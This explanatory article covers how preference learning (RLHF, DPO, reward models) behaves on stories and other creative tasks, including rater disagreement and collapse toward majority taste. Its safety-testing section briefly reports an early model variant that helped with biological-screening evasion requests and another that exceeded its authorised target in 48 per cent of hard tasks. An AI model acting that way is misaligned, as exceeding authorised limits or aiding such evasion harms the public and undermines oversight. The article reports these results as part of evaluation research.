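# Testing alignment methods on creative tasks that have no correct answer

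## Preference learning and tasks with no correct answer

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. The judgements come from people or from another AI model. Developers use these methods to turn a system that predicts text into an assistant with a particular manner and limits. They usually test the result on tasks where nearly everyone agrees about the right behaviour, such as declining a dangerous request. The same training also covers requests for stories, poems and jokes, which have no correct answer. Researchers have begun to use these requests to study what the training does when raters can rely only on their own judgement.

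### Origins

Preference learning grew out of tasks whose goals people could recognise but not write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a formula for a good one. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores.

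Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to prose. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 was given a short passage of fiction and wrote the next sentence or so. Labellers saw four continuations and chose the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons per task, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. The researchers noted that their questions had no "unambiguous ground truth", meaning no standard independent of the raters' opinions. The backflip differs in this respect, because two people watching the robot would agree on whether it landed on its head.

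### One story prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, whose training method later systems built on. One sample prompt is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Open-ended generation and brainstorming, the categories that cover requests like this, made up about 57 per cent of the prompts in the data.

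Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. In a factual example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and other irrelevant topics from the web. Given the bear prompt, a base model might write the story or add nine more prompts from an imagined classroom worksheet, since both are plausible continuations.

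Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of this uncertainty. Labellers write example answers, in this case a story about the bear, and the model trains on them using the same next-word prediction as before. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model reliably answers a request for a story with a story, but the examples don't show which of two acceptable stories readers prefer.

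That information comes from comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several bear stories, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced six to 36 pairs. The labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the labellers' choices. It takes the prompt and one story and outputs a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

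P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to story A, in which a seal teaches a bear to swim, and a score of 1 to story B, in which the two animals share a sandwich. The predicted chance that a labeller picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, so here it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

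Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore be compared only within one prompt, a limitation that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of learned rewards. If the bear story scores 2 and a limerick written for another prompt scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is the better piece of writing.

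With a reward model in hand, the developers can run reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure then goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes bear stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring stories become more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers compared. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to story y, and π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy (usually the SFT model), the quantity to maximise is, on average over the stories the model writes,

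r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a story that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.3 points of reward.

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a model trained without the penalty to satisfy an automatic classifier of positive sentiment. It produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily" with exclamation marks. In their story tasks, labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty also protects variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, count that among its benefits, while Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame it for making models favour majority taste when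 raters disagree.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible bear story, which is hopeless, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains contains nothing except the two language models:

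P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula written for a difference of scores. Developers can now train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, again by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If training has doubled the probability of story A and halved that of story B, then with β at 0.1 the formula gives A a 53 per cent chance of being the labeller's choice. If the labeller did choose A, training continues to raise A's probability relative to B's. DPO keeps both the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL penalty, so in theory it also inherits any problems they cause on creative tasks.

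Current models usually also undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code the model wrote. No program can check the bear story this way, so developers use a learned reward for such tasks instead. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, they also do so for most of alignment.

### Three ways to score a story

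The reward model described above is a scalar reward model, which takes in one text and outputs one number with no explanation. A generative reward model learns to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade outputs, with no special training for the task.

The field often uses these terms more loosely. Lambert treats generative reward modelling and AI judging as one topic, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the AI judge as the most common generative reward model. The distinction still matters for creative work, because a trained scorer has learned the taste of a particular group of raters, while a judge without that training relies on the taste it acquired in general training and the criteria in its prompt.

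Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, applied all three to the same pairs of stories, which users of a Reddit writing forum had posted in answer to a shared prompt. Upvotes determined which story in each pair counted as preferred. The scalar model scored each story separately, and the higher score won. The generative model read both stories and named a winner. One version was trained on rationales written by GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. Another was trained to output only the letter A or B, which makes it a borderline case, since it is built as a generative model but gives no reasons for its choice. The AI judges received both stories with a list of criteria and had to give an explanation before choosing. Because such judges tend to favour a story for its position, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

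Separate scores let a developer rank 64 bear stories without comparing them in pairs. A written rationale takes more compute to generate, but it lets a reader dispute the reasoning, for instance by objecting that the verdict turned on the plot and ignored the prose. However, nothing guarantees that the stated reason produced the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recounts how training for generative reward models has moved from prompting to fine-tuning and lately to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For stories, a verdict can be verified only against a choice that some human made, which is itself a preference.

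### What "no ground truth" can mean

People who say a story has no correct answer may mean any of three things, each of which causes a different problem for the pipeline.

**Many answers are equally good.** A reader may like two answers equally. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no clear right answer. The Bradley–Terry formula handles ties well enough, since equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, but collecting useful data is harder. Labellers who must choose between answers they like equally will choose more or less at random. No reward model can predict those choices, so low accuracy on such pairs is little evidence against the model. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie, which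 counted as half a vote for each clip, and they left out pairs that raters called incomparable.

Competent judges differ. Suppose one reader prefers the swimming lesson and another the sandwich, and each would make the same choice again next week. Neither has made a mistake. When Ziegler and colleagues did the happiness task themselves, they picked the same continuation out of four only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, even though they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time across prompts of all kinds.

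Figures like these cannot tell settled differences of taste from indifference or carelessness. If each pair has only one label, data from readers with firm and opposite tastes can look the same as data from readers who were guessing. Asking each person to judge the same pair twice would distinguish the two cases, but the standard method does not require it. In a related test, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent. This is decent evidence that the reward models had not merely memorised the habits of particular people, but weaker evidence of shared taste. Each group had several labellers, which averages out individual leanings, and the test mixed stories with summaries and factual questions.

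**Quality is partly a property of the whole set of outputs.** A bear story with a seal called Sandy may be good, but if a thousand people send the same prompt and all get a seal called Sandy, something has gone wrong that can't be seen in any single story. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Each story was well formed, but they found the same name, gender and family relationship recurring across 100 stories. Both printed samples feature a Dr. Amelia caring for her ailing father.

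The mathematics of the pipeline allows this failure because the reward model scores one story at a time, so repetition across stories does not affect the score. A model that writes its top-scoring bear story every time gets an average reward at least as high as a model that varies its stories. Only the KL penalty depends on how the model spreads its probability over different stories, and it measures distance from the reference model, not variety. Better raters, or even perfect agreement among them, would not fix this, since a label records only which of two stories is better. Finding the repetition requires drawing many stories from the same prompt and comparing them.

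## What safety tests can show about a training method

Most tests of safety training use requests whose right answer is known in advance. A tester who asks for help making a nerve agent knows the model should refuse, and can grade the reply without relying on personal taste. This makes the results easy to count but limits what they can show about the training.

### How a safety test scores a model

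The most common measure is the rate of harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests with which the model helps. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so testers also measure the rate of wrongful refusals, using harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that helps with 4 of 200 dangerous requests and refuses 10 of 200 harmless ones has rates of 2 and 5 per cent, while a model that refuses all 400 has rates of 0 and 100 per cent.

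Reward models need a different test, in which researchers give the model a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and count how often it scores the safe one higher. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. High accuracy means that the training signal favours safe replies on pairs like these, though a reward model that does well on general benchmarks may do much worse on creative writing.

Scores on such tests can change quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help evading biological screening. With the separate filters around the model switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time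 without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A result like this is good evidence that a model behaves as intended on the kind of request tested. It is weaker evidence about a training method, because two released models usually differ in many ways. It also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that fails on 1 per cent of requests has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent prompts without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Real users may also send requests unlike any in the test. OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

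### One refusal and one story

Even a perfect and perfectly general score can hide a large difference between training methods. Imagine two methods applied to the same starting model. Method A produces a model that answers every dangerous request with the same sentence, "I can't help with that." The model from method B also refuses every time, but it words each refusal afresh. A tester then sends each model 200 requests for a story about a bear at the beach. Model A returns the same competent story 200 times, and model B writes 200 different ones. Readers compare the stories in pairs, one from each model, without knowing which is which. The results might look like this:

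| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Story comparisons won | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Different stories written | 1 | 200 |

Both methods get full marks on the refusal test. Method A does better in the story comparison, because each reader sees its story only once and finds it slightly better than the alternative. Only the last row shows that model A has failed at the task.

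Repetition does little harm in a refusal. The thousandth identical refusal withholds the nerve agent recipe as well as the first did, and the updated variant in SecureBio's test would have earned the same score whether it repeated one stock sentence or wrote a new one each time. However, refusals can be better or worse. Someone who asks about a lethal dose in despair needs a different reply from someone who asks out of bravado. A test could grade refusals for tact and usefulness, but the graders would then have to decide which of two acceptable refusals they preferred, and the test would no longer have an answer key.

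Near-unanimous opinion also hides a method's tendency to exaggerate the majority view. If 99 raters in 100 want a refusal, the exaggeration changes the outcome for almost nobody.

### When safety raters disagree

The contrast so far assumes that people agree about what is safe. They agree about nerve agents, but the safety of much of what chatbots produce is less clear. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces a conversation in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether that reply was unsafe for any reason.

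The conversation comes from a project designed to measure such disagreement. Most annotation work collects three to five ratings per conversation, too few to show how opinion is spread. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more, using a corpus in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply within five turns. For one set, 123 raters in the United States, recruited across age and ethnic groups, each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

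Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. Of these verdicts, 33 per cent were unsafe, just over 60 per cent safe and 6 per cent unsure. The researchers found a high level of disagreement among raters of the same conversation. The totals alone don't show this, since the raters could all have judged the same third of the conversations unsafe.

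Each of the 350 conversations also had a label from one of the company's trust-and-safety experts, which a pool of five experts had verified. The majority of the raters disagreed with the expert label in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. Mistakes by individual raters are a poor explanation, because a majority of about a hundred people averages most of them out. The experts probably applied a stricter standard, and since they also write the guidelines for raters, they may have had company policy in mind when the raters did not. If a developer trained a model on the majority's labels and tested it on the experts', about a third of the labels would conflict regardless of how the model performed.

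An ordinary panel's label also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If one person in three considers a conversation unsafe, most members of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it unsafe about 26 per cent of the time. The published label would then look like a fact about the conversation, even though another panel would probably have called it safe.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared demographic groups, with less clear results. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, but white raters ranked highest on the share of a group that chose its most popular answer. The disagreement rates don't apply to every kind of safety test, because the researchers selected provocative conversations, about 22 per cent of them on racial topics and 14 per cent on politics. Raters would surely agree more about plain requests for weapons.

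### Noise or sincere difference

Raters also disagree in the data that developers use for training. HH-RLHF is a widely used dataset of human choices between assistant replies, based on helpfulness or harmlessness. Slocum and colleagues, who trained on it, report a 37 per cent disagreement rate between raters and say researchers believe much of the variation is random noise.

The disagreement rate alone can't show whether raters are making mistakes or have different preferences. Suppose all raters hold the same opinion, but each picks the wrong reply by mistake with probability e. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). This equals 0.37 when e is about 0.245, or nearly one time in four. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair about a quarter of the population prefers the less popular reply. Two randomly chosen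 raters then disagree with the same probability, 37 per cent. Real data will be a mixture of the two, with easy pairs and hard ones.

Whether a training method should favour the majority depends on which explanation is right. If the minority choices are mistakes, favouring the majority helps to cancel them, as a vote cancels individual errors. Slocum and colleagues give such mistakes as a possible reason why reproducing raters' choices in exact proportion can lower quality. If the choices are sincere, favouring the majority erases the tastes of a quarter of the population. The researchers also describe randomness worth keeping. A person who doesn't care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence will choose unpredictably, and a model that always used the same one would write less varied prose.

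Aroyo and colleagues, by contrast, treat differences between raters as diversity and don't assume that they should be removed. Yet they acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and unclear items. Their screening removed the most obviously careless raters, but an attentive person can still misread a conversation. Asking raters why they disagree helps identify the cause.

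### Choosing between safety research proposals

In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Much of this research concerns the risks of future systems, so nobody can look up which project would have helped more. The researchers therefore used the preferences of experienced people, and recorded them discussing their differences.

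Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals written by researchers for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. To check the result, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

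At first the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 per cent across all revised judgements. Agreement was 59 per cent among judgements made with strong confidence before discussion. It was 68 per cent among those made with strong confidence afterwards, but these supplied only 65 of the 353 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often a proposal could appear. This produced 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent. The consensus is therefore largely a result of keeping pairs on which experts agreed and leaving out many more on which they didn't.

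The recorded discussions provide direct evidence about noise, which HH-RLHF lacks. An AI model sorted the disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found the text confusing, and in 9 per cent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Clearer text, closer reading or a literature search might therefore have prevented about a third of the disagreements. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, which an experiment could in principle settle. In 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is the closest of these causes to a difference of taste. The rest came from ambiguity about how far a proposal answered its question, or from other reasons. These shares may depend on the conditions. The researchers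 had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, about six minutes each, and might have misread fewer with more time.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60 per cent of the time. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Newer models did not reliably score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 51 per cent, while the earlier Opus 4.5 scored 54. A model guessing on all 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times in 20, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The lack of clear progress is more informative, because newer models have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers.

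Models may have scored low partly because they favoured proposals that answered the question well, although the instructions told both people and models not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the label 31 per cent of the time when it could see the question and 47 per cent when it couldn't. Baig and colleagues call this an instruction-following bias. Preference learning is a plausible source because it rewards models for answering what people ask, but the study didn't compare models before and after that training.

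A wrong answer on this benchmark also differs from one on a refusal test, because it shows only that the model disagreed with one researcher's choice. On 16 of the pairs, most of the outside judgements went against the researcher's label, and Fable 5 agreed with the label on 56 per cent of those pairs. It is hard to say whether a model with better judgement would have scored higher or lower on them.

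### Consensus and subject matter

When testing a training method, the important distinction is between tasks on which informed people agree and tasks on which they don't. Safety and creative work each include both kinds. Informed people agree that a model should refuse to help with a nerve agent, but they often disagree about provoked conversations and research proposals. Creative requests include requirements that anyone can check, such as that a limerick has five lines or that a bear story includes a bear. Even judgements of style can strongly favour one option, as they did when Ziegler and colleagues' labellers compared continuations for happiness.

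Whether people agree on the best answer is also separate from whether they need many different answers. People dispute which borderline chatbot replies are safe, but they seldom need a thousand different ones. Stories, poems and jokes are useful for testing preference learning because people usually disagree about which are best and also want variety. A developer can use the same set of outputs to see whose taste the model has adopted and how much variety is left.

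## Theory: the training objective when raters disagree

Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer story A, in which a seal teaches a bear to swim, and 20 per cent prefer story B, in which the two share a sandwich. A model trained on these choices could write A every time, or it could write A about 80 per cent of the time and B the rest, to match the range of tastes. With the settings developers normally use, the training objective favours a model that writes A almost every time.

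### From a split vote to a trained model

Slocum and colleagues derive this from the two formulas at the heart of RLHF. If a share p of raters prefers A, the reward model fits the data best when it predicts a probability of exactly p. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that fixes the gap between the two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

For an 80–20 split the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. The language model that maximises the penalised objective gives each story a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β). Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B removes the constant Z:

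π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Putting the gap from the first formula into the second gives the result:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Each story's probability is proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. The result also holds for DPO.

When β is 1, the exponent is also 1, and a model whose reference version had no preference would reproduce the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. With an exponent of 10, the trained model writes A with probability p^10 / (p^10 + (1 − p)^10). If we repeatedly drew ten raters at random and kept only the unanimous panels, the same share of those panels would choose A.

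### Consensus and close votes

The effect depends heavily on how evenly the raters divide. These figures assume that β is 0.1 and that the reference model is equally likely to write either output:

| Raters preferring A and B | Odds of A after training | Model's output, A and B | Rise in A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | about 9 × 10^19 to 1 | 100–0, to any visible precision | 1 point |
| 80–20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999–0.0001 | 20 points |
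| 55–45 | 7.4 to 1 | 88–12 | 33 points |

A 99–1 split is typical of a plainly dangerous request, where A refuses and B gives the recipe. The odds change enormously, but the share of refusals rises by only one percentage point, which hardly anyone would object to. A model that reproduced the raters' split would give the recipe once in every hundred requests.

When raters split 80–20, the minority's preference almost disappears from the output. A user would have to ask for about 727,000 stories to have an even chance of seeing the sandwich. At 55–45, the sandwich appears in 12 stories out of 100 instead of 45. A's share rises most for splits near 60–40, where it reaches 98 per cent. With β at 0.01, even a 55–45 split produces odds of about 500 million to one in favour of A.

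This is why a test built on consensus has trouble detecting the problem. Suppose one model sharpens the vote in this way and another reproduces it. Over 200 dangerous requests with a 99–1 split, the sharpened model would comply with none and the proportional model with about two. Over 200 requests for a bear story with an 80–20 split, the sharpened model would write no sandwich stories and the proportional model about 40. With a 55–45 split, they would write about 24 and 90 sandwich stories, respectively.

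### What the KL penalty protects

Whether the KL penalty protects variety depends partly on what counts as a collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every output the reference model can produce above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish how far above zero that probability stays. In the 80–20 case, the sandwich story has a probability of about one in a million, which still satisfies the theorem.

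GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the same ratio for rewards from any source. The ratio grows exponentially with the difference in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, the better-scoring answer becomes 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. On this account, successful training itself reduces diversity, so a better optimisation algorithm would not solve the problem. Changing the penalty may not help either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the trained and reference models in the formula, can also concentrate on one answer, although some developers had hoped it would preserve variety. A plain bonus for randomness has the same weakness when its weight is small.

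What β does control is the exchange rate between reward and familiarity. Two answers come out equally likely when

r(B) − r(A) = β (log π₀(A) − log π₀(B))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to give the first. The formula predicts that the trained model will start to favour the second answer when β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the model moves from the familiar answer to the higher-scoring one, and it gives the two about equally often only near the crossing point.

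The same formula shows how much the worked cases depend on equal reference probabilities. If raters split 80–20 against the sandwich story, the trained model would be equally likely to write either story only if the reference model were about a million times as likely to write the sandwich one. A ratio that large can arise from small differences, because the probability of a story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and pieces of words from which the model builds text. An average difference of 0.05 in log-probability per token is enough over 280 tokens. The reference probabilities can therefore outweigh a large majority of raters on a particular pair of texts. The worked cases apply more easily to two kinds of story, each with many possible wordings, that the reference model produces about equally often.

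Slocum and colleagues object that a single coefficient, β, controls both parts of the KL penalty. The entropy term favors spreading probability over many outputs, and the cross-entropy term favors text that is likely under the reference model. Lowering β to give the reward more weight weakens both terms. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight.

### Familiarity as a tie-breaker

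If raters split exactly evenly between two answers, the exponent is the same for both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If a model was twice as likely to write one of two equally good stories as the other before training, it will still be twice as likely afterwards. So far, the theory predicts no further loss of variety among stories of equal merit.

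Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real preference data breaks such ties. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Raters with this typicality bias would prefer the more conventional of two equally good stories. The researchers represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

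r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the merit of the answer, and α measures how much raters favour text that a base model finds likely. The formula uses the reference model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity. (The full version includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels.) In the optimal policy, the new term contributes a factor of exp(α log π₀(y) / β), which is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π₀(y) already there gives

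π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

Among stories of equal merit, the last factor is constant, so only the power term affects their relative probabilities. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6, so a story that was twice as likely as another becomes 64 times as likely. As α/β grows, the model approaches writing only the most familiar story, even though no raters in this example have outvoted others on merit. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes that a perfectly estimated reward can still contain the bias, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

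*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measures each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the difference predicts which answer raters found more helpful. The difference was predictive under both base models, with α estimated at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 available pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

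The researchers also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because these pairs were not matched on correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets.

The estimates are good evidence that α is positive for answers like those in HelpSteer. However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if the more typical one is easier to follow, some of the estimated effect of familiarity is actually an effect of merit. Correctness is also a poor measure of a story's merit, so the argument that α is positive for fiction too depends largely on the psychology.

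The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Putting 0.57 and a β of 0.1 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a ratio of 2 to 1 into about 104 to 1. But the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the 0.57 estimate uses the average per token. For a 200-token story, the average is the total divided by 200, so the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, and the same ratio would become 2.04 to 1. For a 20-token joke, the exponent would be about 1.29. Typicality bias of the measured size might therefore matter more for jokes than for stories, unless raters respond to familiarity in some way that the average doesn't capture.

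### More than two stories

Most creative prompts have far more than two possible answers. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to any number of answers, provided that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry pattern. In the extended formula, p is the share of people whose favourite is a given story. Suppose four bear stories are the favourites of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of readers. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the model writes the first about 94.6 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of readers prefer a different one. It writes the second about 5.3 per cent of the time, the third 0.1 per cent, and the fourth almost never.

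Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse what reward models learn when readers have different tastes, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

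*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over a candidate that would win every head-to-head vote. Suppose raters also compare a story C, in which the bear gets sunburnt, and 60 per cent rank the stories A, B, C while the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Story A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it averages 60 per cent. Story B gets 40 per cent against A but 100 per cent against C, so it averages 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, and with β at 0.1 the trained model writes B about 95 per cent of the time. Without story C, which every rater ranks below B, the model would have written A 98 per cent of the time.

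Divisive work can also do badly under this rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so the average value still equalled the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average. Option 0.9 has a higher average value than option 0.7 but a lower Borda count (0.5 against 0.8), which ties it with an option that everyone values at 0.4. If the options were stories, one that half the readers loved would lose to one that all of them found fairly good.

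This happens because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information, and the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from such choices. They also note that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value when differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. This condition may roughly hold for factual answers, but it's less plausible for fiction, where some stories divide readers much more than others. The average is also not always the better guide, since following it could mean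 catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Hidden context also matters for safety when raters apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. A developer can separate these labels because the dataset records which question each rater answered, but datasets of story preferences seldom record which criteria each rater applied.

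The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related texts and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result describes the ranking a reward model would reach on a fixed set of texts, but it doesn't predict exactly which story a particular training run will favour.

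### Unfinished training and imperfect rewards

All these results describe a fully optimised model. Real training stops earlier, which probably weakens the effect without reversing it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, under idealised training with no penalty, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the difference in their rewards. Stopping halfway would then still amplify the majority's preference, but by less.

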